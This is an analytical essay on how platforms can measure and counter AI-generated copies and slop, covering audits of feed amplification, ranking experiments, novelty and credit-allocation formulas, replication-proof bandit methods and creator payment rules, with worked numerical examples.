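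Spotify's figures count the tracks it has acted against. In October 2026 the company said it had removed more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from its recommendations. *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) gives the period as the year so far, while *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) gives it as the past twelve months. Both also mention 75 million spam tracks that Spotify deleted outright, but that number may be old, because eWeek's *Spotify Removes 75M AI Spam Tracks in Major Crackdown* (2025) reported it thirteen months earlier. Removals rise when uploads increase, detection improves or the rules get stricter, so a rising count doesn't show whether the feed contains more slop or less. Neither total shows how much people listened to these tracks.

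### Exposure and amplification

The share of copied material in a feed doesn't show whether the feed amplified it. If 59% of a feed is AI slop, the feed has amplified slop only if slop makes up less than 59% of the material it could choose from. Kapwing concedes this limit in its YouTube test, saying that only Google can tell whether the algorithm or the number of uploads produced the result.

Showing amplification takes a second ranking for comparison:

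amplification = copy share under the tested ranking / copy share under the baseline

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, made this kind of comparison on X without the company's help. For 24 days in November 2024 they ran 1,120 accounts, each operated by a language model with a fixed persona based on US census data and political surveys. Every account browsed both the algorithmic For You feed and the reverse-chronological Following feed, and the model chose which posts to like and authors to follow. Across more than 200,000 impressions, the For You feed contained more toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning content than the Following feed.

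They did not look for copies, but an auditor could run a copy detector over posts collected in the same way. They also varied an account's stated age, gender or location while keeping its behavior the same, so an auditor could use their design to test whether copies reach some groups more than others.

Comparing a For You feed with a chronological baseline can overstate how much ranking amplifies copies. A Following feed draws mostly on accounts the user chose, while a For You feed draws on the whole platform, where most copies are. A higher copy share in the For You feed could therefore come from the larger pool and not from the ranking. The platform itself can isolate the effect of scoring by ordering the same candidates once by score and once at random. If copies fill 5% of the top places in the random order and 10% in the scored order, scoring has amplified them by a factor of 2. The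 similarity search that chose the candidates may also have favored copies, so the platform should repeat the comparison with candidates drawn at random from all eligible items.

Both shares need the error correction before their ratio is calculated. With 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, true shares of 10% and 5% produce flag rates of 10.8% and 6.4%. The ratio of the flag rates is 1.7 instead of 2, because false positives inflate the smaller share proportionally more.

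### Testing a ranking change

Platforms usually test a new ranking by showing it to a random 1% of viewers and comparing them with everyone else. This measures how the new ranking redistributes views among existing videos and whether viewers stay as satisfied. It provides almost no evidence of how suppliers will respond, because both groups see videos from the same suppliers, who still earn 99% of their income under the old ranking.

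Suppose a copy costs $10 to make and earns $20, and the new score would cut its views by 80%. During a 1% test, the imitator's revenue falls by only 16 cents, too little to change what the imitator does. After a full launch, it falls to $4. The imitator might then quit, and the launch would work better than the test indicated. But if $5 of extra editing disguises the copy and restores the full $20, the imitator will pay for it and still make a $5 profit, and the new score will no longer reduce the copy's views.

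Randomizing by creator gives creators a real reason to respond, since the new treatment applies to those in the test group whenever any viewer uses the feed. But creators compete for the same viewers, which adds to the practical difficulties that Hron and colleagues raised. Suppose 50 originators and 50 imitators share 100,000 views equally, 1,000 each, and the platform tests a rule that multiplies an originator's weight by 1.5 on half of the originators. The treated ones get 1,333 views each and everyone else gets 889, so the test shows a gain of 50%. When the platform extends the rule to all 50 originators, each gets 1,200 views, a gain of only 20%. The test overstated the benefit because the treated originators took views from the untreated ones.

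Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one participant's treatment changes another's results. Copying creates other forms of interference. An operator with accounts in both groups can move its uploads to the accounts under the milder rule, so the platform should assign all of an operator's accounts to the same group. Suppliers also imitate the top-ranked items they see, as the herding experiments showed, and they can see top-ranked items from both groups.

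Assigning whole markets reduces these problems. A platform could introduce the rule for everyone in ten language communities and keep the old one in ten others, since people mostly watch videos in languages they understand. The price is precision, because creators in one market have a lot in common. With m creators per market and a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of

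1 + (m − 1) · ρ

For 20 markets of 1,000 creators each and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 11, so the 20,000 creators provide about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. Some interference also remains, because imitators translate videos and dances need no translation.

The test also has to last long enough for suppliers to adapt. Platforms often keep a holdout, a small group of viewers who stay on the old ranking for months after a launch. This helps measure long-term satisfaction, but viewers in the holdout still see what suppliers now make for the new rule, only in a different order. To learn what suppliers would have made under the old rule, the platform has to hold out whole markets and apply any unrelated changes to both groups of markets at the same time. That is difficult for a company that adjusts its weights as often as X does.

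A long test can also record outcomes that a two-week test can't, such as how many originators are still posting after six months and how many new originals appear each week. Imitators in the treated markets have more reason to disguise their copies, so recall will probably fall there first, which lowers the measured copy share and makes the rule seem to work even if it doesn't. Reviewers should therefore estimate recall by hand in both groups of markets.

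### Simulated competitions

Market tests are slow and can hurt real creators, so it makes sense to discard bad rules before testing them that way. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator in which language models play the publishers. In each of 30 games, four or five copies of one model compete for a search query with commercial intent. They see past rankings and rewrite their texts over 30 rounds without knowing the ranking function. Each copy has a persona, such as a student or a professional editor, so that the players differ.

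An earlier contest among students used the same ranking function and lasted seven rounds. The models' texts were more alike than the students' from the start, and the top two texts grew more similar as play went on. Outright copying differed less. With four players, the students' games averaged 3.8 distinct texts, compared with 3.75 or 3.6 for the models, depending on the prompt. In the five-player games, Google's Gemma 2 copied much more than Meta's Llama 3.1, and eventually only about half of Gemma's texts were distinct.

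Telling Llama players not to copy kept more of the texts distinct, but human raters gave the winning texts slightly lower grades for quality and relevance in most rounds. Mordo and colleagues suggest that the instruction prevented players from learning from the winners. If that is right, a rule against copying may discourage some useful imitation, so a designer should measure quality alongside originality.

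Switching among three ranking functions, one based on keywords and two on embeddings, had almost no effect on how the players behaved. The choice of model had the largest effect, followed by the prompt. The ranking functions may have made little difference because all three reward relevance to the query and none rewards being first, so the players faced much the same incentives each time. The simulator can demote players who copy, but the comparison of ranking functions did not test such penalties. Or these players, all small models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, may imitate the winner whatever the rule is, in which case the simulation would be useless for comparing rules. Today's models are far more capable and may respond differently.

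The players also had fewer options than real suppliers. They had no production costs, could not quit or open more accounts, and were told to stay close to their original text. To test a rule that favors originators, a designer would need to add production costs that are lower for copying than for original work, and let players disguise copies or spread them over several accounts. Several different models should compete in the same game, since identical players tend to write alike under any rule.

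Before relying on the simulator's results, the designer can test it on a rule change that the platform has already made. The simulated suppliers start with the content that existed before the change and receive the new rule, and the designer compares what they produce with what real suppliers then posted. If the simulator gets the direction of that shift wrong, the platform should not use it to choose the next rule to try.

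## Writing originality into the ranking score

A platform that can match copies to originals and measure the views of each can start to change the score itself. It first needs a target. In the $1,500 example, the originator spent $1,000 on ten videos to get one hit, so she breaks even only if she keeps two thirds of what the idea earns. If n copies each get m times as many views as the original, her share is

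1 / (1 + n · m)

This is at least two thirds only when n · m is 0.5 or less, which means all the copies together have at most half as many views as the original.

Demoting each copy by a fixed factor rarely achieves this, because imitators can respond by making more copies. Suppose a platform cuts every copy to a tenth of the original's views. With five copies, the originator keeps two thirds of the views. But if a copy costs $1 to make, imitators keep adding copies until each earns about $1, and the original then earns about $10. In general, the originator earns about c / m dollars, where c is the cost of a copy and m is the fraction of the original's views that each copy gets. To earn $1,000, she needs m to be at most c / 1,000, which is a tenth if copies cost $100 and a thousandth if they cost $1. A rule that limits the copies as a group avoids this problem.

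### Showing only the earliest version

The most direct group rule puts near-duplicates into a group G and shows one of them:

shown(G) = the item i in G with the smallest tᵢ

Here tᵢ is the best estimate of when item i first appeared. If the groups and dates are right, all of a group's views go to the originator.

Google already groups very similar pages and, according to its guide to its ranking systems, shows "only the most relevant results", which don't necessarily include the earliest page. Practical Ecommerce notes that the guide doesn't specify how the system chooses. Site owners can add a canonical tag, which names the primary version of a duplicated page, but Practical Ecommerce warns that this isn't foolproof. The tag works best when the republisher cooperates, as when a newspaper licenses an article to a partner, but a scraper has no reason to add it.

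Grouping can also fail because two videos that each resemble a third may not resemble each other. Suppose two videos count as near-duplicates when their distance is at most 0.10, and three videos lie on a line at 0, 0.08 and 0.16. The middle one matches both of the others, but they don't match each other. Software that merges such chains would hide the third video behind the first, even if two potters made them independently. Someone could also post an in-between version to hide a rival's video this way. Comparing each new item only with the earliest member of a group prevents this chaining.

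An imitator's best response is to edit the copy until it falls just outside the group, since a video at a distance of 0.11 gets full exposure and one at 0.10 gets none. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) argues that generative AI can easily produce everything from near-identical paraphrases to loosely related posts, so no threshold reliably separates duplicates from independent work. A penalty that grows gradually with similarity would at least remove the jump in exposure at the boundary.

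### A novelty term

Maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, is the classic gradual penalty. It fills a list one place at a time and chooses the item with the highest value of

λ · rel(i) − (1 − λ) · max sim(i, j)

The maximum runs over the items j already on the list, rel is relevance, sim is similarity, and λ sets the balance between them. Take the potter's glazing video with a relevance of 0.80, a reskin of it with 0.82, and another potter's kiln video with 0.60. The original and the reskin have a similarity of 0.95, and each has a similarity of 0.30 to the kiln video. With λ at 0.5, the scores are:

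| Video | Score for first place | Score for second place |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.400 | 0.400 − 0.475 = −0.075 |
| Reskin | 0.410 | Already placed |
| Kiln video | 0.300 | 0.300 − 0.150 = 0.150 |

The reskin ranks first, the kiln video second and the original last. Ranking by relevance alone would have put the original second. The novelty term penalizes the original for resembling its own imitation, because the formula compares each item with the items already ranked above it.

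Something similar happened in contests that Mordo, Reinman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Search results diversification in competitive search*. Forty students competed in groups of four, over seven rounds, to rank highly for 15 search queries. Some contests ranked texts by relevance alone and others by MMR with equal weights. Nobody told the students there were two ranking methods. MMR reduced imitation. By one measure, the average similarity among the four texts was 0.77, compared with 0.85 under relevance ranking, with no significant loss in ranking quality. But 23% of the texts in first place dropped to third in the next round, compared with 3% under relevance ranking. Mordo and colleagues attribute this to lookalikes that took first place, after which MMR penalized the former leader for resembling them. The former leader was not necessarily an originator, but an originator whose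 hit attracts imitators would be vulnerable in the same way.

The platform can fix the problem in this example by comparing each item only with items published before it. The original then has no similar item before it and scores 0.400. The kiln video, if it is the newest of the three, still scores 0.150, and the reskin drops to 0.410 − 0.475, or −0.065. The similarity measure has to come from a copy detector, because using a recommender's embedding would penalize every potter who posted about glazing after the first.

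*Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what publishers would do under such terms if they knew the ranking function. With a novelty term, a document identical to one ranked above it gets no credit, so the tie-break decides which of the two gets all of it. The model allows the tie-break to reflect outside factors such as PageRank, in which case a famous site could copy the potter's page word for word and take all the credit. Breaking ties by date would protect her from exact copies, but not from an altered copy that scored slightly higher.

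With two publishers, the novelty term leads to a stable outcome in which they publish different documents, but with three there may be no stable outcome, and publishers may keep rewriting. Reinman and colleagues also studied a method meant to increase variety by rewarding documents for covering aspects of a query that higher-ranked ones neglect. But when the aspects are spread symmetrically around an average, every publisher does best by writing the same document aimed at that average.

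Imitators can also look for ways to increase measured novelty without adding anything. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), a study of search results that feed AI answers, notes that documents on the same side of a question can count as dissimilar because their arguments and wording differ. If the similarity measure responds strongly to wording, a paraphrase of the potter's instructions could count as new.

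### Scoring what an item adds

A more direct approach is to reward each item for the value it adds. With v(S) for the value that viewers get from a set of items S, the contribution of item i is

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

The result depends on which other items are in S. Three methods from cooperative game theory choose S differently, and *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) compares how they respond to duplicates. Leave-one-out uses all the other available items as S. The Shapley value averages an item's contribution over all the orders in which the items could have arrived. The Banzhaf value averages it over all possible sets of the other items.

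Suppose the potter's video is worth 10 units to viewers and exact copies add nothing. The last row of the table uses only items that were available before i appeared:

| Method | Original, no copies | Original, one copy | Original, three copies | Three copies combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Banzhaf | 10 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Earlier items only | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

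Leave-one-out gives the original no credit once a single copy exists, because viewers would lose nothing if either one disappeared. The Shapley and Banzhaf values halve the original's credit after one copy, which already puts it below two thirds of what it was. Han and colleagues studied a different threat, a supplier who duplicates its own data to collect more. They proved that duplicating once never lowers that supplier's total under the Shapley value and leaves it unchanged under the Banzhaf value. So a method can remove the gain from duplicating your own work, as the Banzhaf value does here, and still fail to protect that work from someone else's copy.

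Using only earlier items protects the originator and still rewards improvement. In the hypothetical dancing rabbit test, Krogstad would keep five sixths of the credit, and the rabbit's maker would get the remaining sixth for the viewers the rabbit added.

Reinman and colleagues also give a reason to expect less churn when the score is based on added value. They rank each document by what the user would gain from it in the next position, given the documents above it, and prove that at least one stable outcome always exists. In the outcome they construct, the publisher who wins ties writes the most useful document, and each later publisher writes the best addition to the documents before it. If publication dates decided ties, the first of these publishers would be an originator. The proof assumes that publishers know the ranking function and that their payoff equals the user's gain.

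A Google patent granted in 2021 describes how a ranking system could score a document by the text it adds. According to Go Fish Digital's *Original Content and Original Authors Identified by Google*, the method removes common words and cuts a document into short pieces, such as four-word phrases. It credits the earliest document that contains each piece, and the credit can grow with the number of later documents that repeat it. Those later documents get no credit for the piece or lose points. The method can also translate pieces into a common language, so that a translation doesn't count as new, and it can ignore phrases that were in use before a chosen date.

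The patent also allows links to the copies to count toward the original's rank, so a popular copy could raise the rank of the page it copied. A patent doesn't show that Google uses the method. The method is also easy to evade today, because a language model can replace nearly every four-word piece in an article, and the paraphrase would score as almost entirely original. A version that counted facts instead of phrases would be harder to evade, but an imitator could still pad an article with trivial new facts.

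### Trial traffic per idea

Changing the main score won't stop the upload lottery if every new file still gets its own trial. A standard testing method called UCB1 shows why. It gives the next trial view to the upload with the highest value of

average reaction + √(2 · ln t / N)

Here t is the number of trial views given out so far and N is the number this upload has received. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. After 10,000 trial views in total, an upload with 100 of them gets a bonus of 0.43 and one with 1,000 gets 0.14, on a scale where reactions run from 0 to 1. An upload with no views goes ahead of both. Uploading the same video again resets N to zero.

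Shin, Lee and Ok (2021), in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, proved that under UCB1 every supplier gains by adding more copies, however many it already has. Their alternative first uses the UCB1 formula to choose a supplier, with N counting the views of all that supplier's uploads, and then chooses among those uploads in the same way. A supplier's hundred duplicates then share one allotment of views, so suppliers no longer gain by duplicating. Choosing suppliers at random would also remove the incentive, but it would keep sending views to bad suppliers indefinitely.

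Their proof assumes that suppliers know how good their own items are. Most creators don't, and *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi, 2023) shows that the two-step method can then fail, so suppliers can again benefit from duplicating their items. The paper's replacement method runs a fixed number of tests in each step before choosing a winner, instead of adjusting after every view. It is an open question whether a method that adjusts continuously could also work.

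These methods stop suppliers from duplicating their own uploads, provided that the platform can tell which accounts belong to the same supplier. To deal with copies of other people's work, the platform can allot trial traffic per idea, treating each group of near-duplicates as one idea. In a simple rule from Berriaud and colleagues, each item gets a share of

1 / (number of groups · number of items in its group)

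Suppose there are ten ideas, one with 91 versions and nine with one version each. The 91 versions get 91% of the traffic if every upload gets the same trial, but only 10% if every idea does. Equal trials per idea protect the nine other creators, but the originator of the copied idea still gets only about 0.11% of the traffic, the same as each of her imitators.

Berriaud and colleagues build this equality into their method by requiring identical posts to have identical weights. They leave the choice among near-copies to a later ranking step. That step needs dates, because even one copy with equal weight leaves the originator only half of the combined weight. The platform could give the idea's whole trial to the earliest version and let later versions inherit the result. A mediocre video with a 10% chance of passing by luck would then keep that 10% chance, instead of the 88% that 20 separate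 trials would give it. But the platform shouldn't let reactions to later versions lower the earliest one's result, because a rival could then post deliberately bad copies to hurt it.

Berriaud and colleagues average the shares over many similarity thresholds to avoid a sharp boundary between ideas. They prove that a campaign's total visibility has a limit that doesn't depend on how many near-copies it posts. The limit rises only as the copies become more different from one another, and the distance measure determines how different they are. If a reskin counts as distant from its source, it gets the trial meant for a new idea, and the imitator's best plan is to find the easiest edit that increases the distance.

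### A bonus for identified originators

The platform can also estimate the probability that an item is the original, P, and raise its score accordingly:

new score = score · (1 + b · P)

On X, the potter's video gets 0.75 times the copy's score among people who follow only the aggregator. If the platform were certain which video came first, a bonus b of one third would make the scores equal. If it instead assigns a probability of 0.8 to her video and 0.2 to the copy, the scores are equal only when 0.75 · (1 + 0.8b) = 1 + 0.2b, which requires a b of 0.625. If the platform reverses the two probabilities, the same bonus raises the copy's lead from 33% to 78%. Weaker evidence therefore requires a larger bonus, which does more damage when the evidence is wrong. Even a correct bonus that puts her first doesn't guarantee her two thirds of the views.

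Google's treatment of news is the best-known case. When a large organization follows up on a smaller outlet's story, its version can draw as much traffic as the original or more (Engadget, 2019). Google Search usually showed the latest and most comprehensive version. In September 2019, Google announced in *Elevating original reporting in Search* that it had changed its products globally to highlight articles it identified as significant original reporting, and that these articles might stay prominent for longer. Search Engine Land's *Google now gives more preference to original reporting in search* reports that they would stay at the top of a group of related news articles for longer.

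Google also changed its instructions to the more than 10,000 people who rate its results. It asked them to give the highest rating to reporting that revealed information nobody would otherwise have known, and to consider the publisher's reputation, with prizes or a history of original reporting as strong evidence. Google uses the ratings to evaluate and improve its algorithms, not to change the ranking of individual pages.

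The reputation criterion makes the signal harder to fake, because a content farm can't easily win a Pulitzer Prize. But it may also favor a national newspaper over the local one that broke the story. An imitator without a reputation can still make a rewrite look like reporting by adding a quote or a new detail, and Google conceded that originality has no absolute definition.

Google's current guide describes some systems meant to show original content "ahead of those who merely cite it" and others that favor fresher pages for some searches, which can help a follow-up. The Verge's *Google is changing its search algorithm to prioritize original news reporting* remarked in 2019 that nobody outside Google really knew what the change would do, and Google's announcement gave no figures that would show its effect. The case shows that a large company considered an originality signal worth using,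 but not how much traffic the signal returned to originators.

### The costs of overshooting

A score that favors whoever came first gives people a reason to post early. Suppose priority to a hit is worth $1,000 and a ten-second AI sketch of an idea costs $1. An operator who posts a thousand sketches makes a profit if two of them anticipate hits. The potter who spends three weeks on her video could then be scored as an imitator. Scoring added value limits this problem, because a sketch gets credit only for what it gives viewers. If the sketch is worth 5 units and her finished video 100, she still gets 95. A rule that shows only the earliest version would give her nothing if it grouped her video with the sketch.

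Rewarding novelty also encourages trivial variation. An imitator might change a video's background or insert an unrelated scene. A novelty term should therefore raise an item's rank only if viewers value the part that is new.

Improvements and translations can suffer as well. If a platform shows only the earliest version of a video from Douyin, viewers on TikTok who don't understand Chinese lose the translation. The platform could instead show each viewer the earliest version they understand, but then the translator gets all the views in that language. To show people the translation and also give the originator a share of its success, the platform needs a rule for dividing the money in addition to the score.

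*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a similar tension in deciding which AI outputs infringe on existing works. Broad protection preserves creators' earnings but limits what society gains from generative tools, while very weak protection may reduce the incentive to create. The paper also conjectures that creators who anticipate how AI will use their work may shift toward making things at the edges of what already exists.

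Two thirds is the break-even share for one set of costs, so a platform shouldn't apply it everywhere. If the ten videos had cost $20 each instead of $100, the originator would have needed only $200 of the $1,500, or 13%. Guaranteeing her two thirds would then keep useful variations from viewers and give her more than she needs to cover her costs. A platform can estimate the break-even share for each type of content and add a margin, since few people will take risks for years just to break even.

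### Can any objective favor originators?

A skeptic could argue that every ranking term that rewards originality will eventually stop working. A platform can't observe origin directly, so it has to use a proxy. Imitators can fake any proxy, and generative AI keeps making that easier.

A platform can observe when a file arrives, but not who thought of it. No score based only on an item's content and audience can separate an original from an exact copy shown to the same people. The payment rules that Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) study in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* have this property by design, because they depend on how well items match viewers and not on who made them. Yao, Li and colleagues call rules that depend on identity less realistic because of fairness concerns. A designer who wants to favor originators has to let the score depend on some history, such as the order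 in which files arrived, which the platform does observe.

Some stand-ins for originality are harder to fake than others, which weakens the claim that imitators can imitate them all. Polished writing and a plausible set of drafts are easy to fake. But an imitator who downloads the potter's video on Tuesday can't give it a Monday upload time on the same platform or get an independent timestamp for a day that has passed. The imitator can still post the video on another platform or change it until the system no longer compares it with hers. Dates are therefore hard to forge, but they help only to the extent that the platform can accurately match copies with originals.

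Generative AI has made it easier to rewrite text and alter video, but this doesn't always lead to more imitation. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) found that publishers in ranking contests tended to mimic earlier winners, but did so somewhat less when they could use generative AI tools, possibly because the tools gave them material they would otherwise have taken from those winners. The contests were among people using 2024 tools, so they are weak evidence about operators who run today's agents at scale.

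Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow without a comparison of costs and rewards. Suppose proof of originality costs an originator a and an imitator z, and brings a reward of r. Only originators will supply it if

a < r < z

The potter already has her unedited footage, so submitting it costs her almost nothing. If an imitator would have to spend $60 to fake convincing footage, a $50 reward gives only the potter a reason to submit footage.

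Under this condition, a fake must cost more than it earns, although defenders of originality terms often reply that only relative cost matters. Suppose AI makes everything ten times cheaper, so that the fake costs $6. Faking still costs far more than submitting real footage, but a $50 reward now attracts imitators. In the $1,500 example, a single copy that passes as an original and shares the income equally earns $750. To deter it, making and disguising the copy would have to cost more than $750 on average, including failed attempts. Few signals in a short-video feed are likely to be that expensive to fake, so a platform would have to combine several or reduce what a successful fake earns.

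Repeated revision can help if the platform revises its score faster than imitators adapt. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that a one-time correction may fail because the feedback loop keeps running and can bring the old disparities back. Suppose a platform introduces a new term every 13 weeks. If imitators need 26 weeks to find a way around each one, every term works until the next arrives. If their agents need one week, each term works for about 8% of the time. Web search shows that a company can keep a ranking usable for decades by revising it, but spammers had to build sites and obtain links, which took longer than editing a video does now.

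The skeptic has shown that content and engagement alone can't identify an originator, and that a fixed proxy for originality is unsafe once faking it costs less than it earns. This doesn't rule out a changing combination of dates, matching and evidence that is expensive to fake. The defenders have proved that particular rules can limit the gains from duplication, but their proofs assume a reliable measure of similarity or knowledge of who controls each account. Neither side has shown what share originators would keep on a commercial feed after imitators adapted. The most a ranking score can do to penalize a copy is give it no views, so an imitator who spent $1 making it loses only that $1.

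## Setting rewards so that original work pays

Payments give a platform more options than ranking scores do. The platform can withhold a copy's earnings or send them to the person whose work the copy uses. Payment rules also affect which kinds of work people find worth making, and some can favor work for underserved tastes without anyone having to determine who made something first.

### Paying for what viewers would otherwise lack

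In their 2023 paper on creator rewards, Yao and colleagues call a payment rule merit-based if better-matched items earn more, irrelevant ones earn nothing, and nobody's pay rises because a rival improved. They call it monotone if the total paid to all creators never falls when one improves. They proved that any rule with both properties, such as paying by views, can leave many viewers badly served.

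Suppose a platform has ten creators and 20 viewers. Eleven viewers like dance videos, and each of the other nine has a hobby nobody else shares. Each creator can serve one taste, at no cost, and the platform pays $1 per viewer, split equally among the creators who match that viewer's taste. If everyone makes dance videos, each creator earns $1.10. Switching to a hobby would earn only $1, so nobody switches. If each viewer watches one item, only 11 viewers are satisfied, although the ten creators could satisfy all 20. In large markets of this kind, where each viewer watches K items, total welfare is at most K / (K + 1) of what is possible, or half when K is 1.

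Yao and colleagues therefore gave up monotonicity. Their backward rewarding mechanism ranks items for each viewer by match score σ and pays the creator in place i

fᵢ(σᵢ − σᵢ₊₁) + fᵢ₊₁(σᵢ₊₁ − σᵢ₊₂) + … + fₙσₙ

The weights f never increase down the ranking. A creator's pay depends only on its own rank and the scores at or below that rank, which explains the name. If viewers watch only the top item, the platform can set f₁ to 1 and the other weights to 0, so the top creator earns its lead over the runner-up. Two equally good dance videos then earn nothing, while the only pottery video earns $1. In the example, one creator ends up with the dance audience and earns $11, and each of the other nine covers a hobby.

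When the weights match the attention viewers give each position, the formula gives a creator a reward exactly equal to what viewers would lose if the creator's item disappeared. Any change that raises a creator's payoff then raises total welfare by the same amount. Creators who keep making such changes end up in an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

The researchers simulated ten creators who adjusted their content by trial and error, first with invented viewers and then with 2,550 users from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Overall, backward rewards produced more welfare than rewarding creators for exposure or engagement, mainly by serving people with less common tastes. The advantage shrank when creators found it harder to leave their usual style. Real creators usually find this hard, so the smaller gain is probably the better guide.

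None of the simulated creators could make a cheap copy of a rival's hit, and copying exposes a weakness in this leave-one-out approach. An exact copy and its original both earn nothing, so an imitator who wants the platform's money has no reason to post one, but a slightly better copy earns money and leaves the original with nothing. Suppose a perfect score is worth $1,000 and the potter's video scores 0.80, which earns her $800 when there is no copy. If an imitator spends $1 on a reskin that scores 0.82, the reskin earns $20 and her video earns nothing. The imitator makes $19, and the potter loses $800. To prevent this, the platform would have to merge copies with their source before applying the formula.

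The rule requires a match score for every item and an estimate of how attention falls with rank. Fake engagement can distort it by raising the score of the creator who buys it and by shrinking the lead of whoever ranks just above. Yao and colleagues leave open how to handle errors in the scores and how to keep payments within a budget.

Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea on real traffic. In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, they give more weight to groups of viewers whom current content serves badly. A platform can apply the weights to creators' pay or to the number of candidates it considers for each viewer, which lets more creators discover a neglected audience. They tried the second option for three weeks on a leading short-video platform, measured satisfaction by likes per impression, and found significant gains in engagement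 and content diversity. They did not change pay, so the test supports the aim of backward rewarding more than the rule itself. Three weeks also gives creators little time to change what they make.

### When one creator's effort improves another's work

An AI writing tool may retrieve the potter's tutorial and help someone else write a better one. Economists call such a benefit a spillover. Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Content Creation with Spillovers*, model it by letting each creator choose an effort x between 0 and 1. In one version, the quality of creator i's work is

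Qᵢ = xᵢ (qᵢ + Σ qᵢⱼ xⱼ)

Here qᵢ is what creator i can achieve alone, and qᵢⱼ is how much creator j's effort adds. Multiplying by xᵢ means that creators who work harder also gain more from others' work.

In one of their examples, which fits the potter and someone who remakes her videos, her quality is 0.5x₁ and the remaker's is x₁x₂, so the remake is worthless without her effort. Full effort costs either of them 0.25. If the platform divides one unit of attention in proportion to quality, her share is

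0.5x₁ / (0.5x₁ + x₁x₂) = 1 / (1 + 2x₂)

When the original creator works harder, the remake improves by the same percentage as her own video. The extra effort doesn't help her outrank it, so she gains by doing less. If both creators stop making an effort, the platform splits attention equally, and a tiny effort would then win her all of it. But that effort gives the remaker something to build on again, so there is no pure equilibrium. Winner-takes-all can fail even without spillovers, because the winner slackens once the loser has given up, and the loser then comes back.

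Ohayon and colleagues propose provisional allocation, which reserves a share pᵢ of attention for each creator and releases it according to quality:

Uᵢ = pᵢQᵢ − cᵢ(xᵢ)

U is the creator's payoff and c is the cost of effort. The shares add up to at most 1, and whatever a creator doesn't earn goes to filler content, never to a rival. Suppose the potter's share is 0.6 and the remaker's is 0.4. At full effort, the potter nets 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.25, or 0.05, and the remaker nets 0.4 × 1 − 0.25, or 0.15, so both work. If the platform swapped the shares, the potter would lose 0.05 at full effort, so she would stop, and the remake would become worthless too. The originator needs the larger share here even though the remake is twice as good as her video.

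With any fixed shares, the rule has a pure equilibrium that is at least as good as every other one, both for each creator and for total quality. But choosing the best shares is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time, and even getting reasonably close to the best answer is hard in the worst case. The difficulty is that a given share may be enough to get a creator to work only if certain others are working, so the platform has to search for groups whose members support one another. When spillovers are small, the platform can ignore them while choosing the shares and still be guaranteed a minimum result. On large random networks, giving shares first to the creators who need the smallest ones comes close to the best result.

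A platform would need to know everyone's costs and whose work helps whose, though it would not have to observe effort or publication dates. Finding out whose work helps whose is nearly as hard as tracing copies to their sources. If the platform measures quality by engagement, a creator can buy engagement to claim the rest of a reserved share. An operator could also open more accounts, unless the platform makes those accounts split the operator's existing share. Ohayon and colleagues have tested their method for choosing shares only in simulations.

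### A bonus for items that earn well

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, asks how a platform can encourage handmade work when it can't detect AI. In the model, a creator's revenue from an item is

(1 − γ)(p / q)^α

The platform keeps a fraction γ of revenue. For each type of item, p measures how many viewers want it and q measures how much of it exists, while α determines how strongly scarcity raises earnings. A creator can make an item of a chosen type by hand at a cost, or have an AI generate one for free without exact control over the result.

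One of Chaimanowong's examples works as a small case if we assume a perfect match between content and tastes brings in $100 per viewer. The platform keeps 85%, α is ½, and handmade work costs $15. Half the viewers want mainstream items and half want niche ones, but 90% of the AI's output is mainstream. There are as many creators as viewers, and each creator posts one item.

Without a bonus, niche items earn $28.12 and mainstream ones $11.45. A niche creator who works by hand nets $13.12. A creator who uses AI also nets $13.12 on average, because one in ten AI-made items happens to be niche. If more people worked by hand, niche earnings would fall and some would switch back to AI. Handmade work therefore covers its cost only while niche items are scarce, which leaves half the viewers sharing 14% of the content.

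Now the platform pays $9 to every item that earns at least $20.14, however its creator made it:

| | No bonus | $9 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Creators who work by hand | 5% | 20% |
| Niche share of all content | 14% | 28% |
| Earnings of a niche item before the bonus | $28.12 | $20.14 |
| Earnings of a mainstream item | $11.45 | $12.48 |
| Platform's profit per viewer | $78.34 | $80.25 |

About 29% of the items that receive the bonus are AI-generated items that happen to be niche. Even so, the better mix of content brings in more revenue for the platform than the bonuses cost.

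This result depends heavily on the 85% cut. Chaimanowong gives 30% to 45% as typical for companies such as Meta and YouTube. Suppose the platform keeps 45%, and making an item by hand still costs as much as an item would earn in a balanced market, which is now $55. By the same formulas, moving the niche from 14% to 28% of content would bring the platform about $2.30 per viewer and cost it more than $9 in bonuses. A platform with an ordinary commission might therefore need a reason other than this year's profit to pay those bonuses.

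One such reason is the quality of future AI models. Chaimanowong simulated ten periods in which each new model trained on the platform's latest content. Without a bonus, the content drifted toward a type that few viewers wanted. The best bonus tested raised total profit by about 8%, though this simulation assumed that the platform took a 90% cut.

The size of the bonus has to suit its threshold. If the bonus is too large for the threshold, creators crowd into the niche, niche items fall below the threshold and lose the bonus, and the creators leave. Chaimanowong argues that chance differences in earnings would smooth out these swings in practice. Better AI weakens the case for a bonus. If 20% of the AI's output were niche, the platform in the example would do best to offer no bonus and let everyone use AI.

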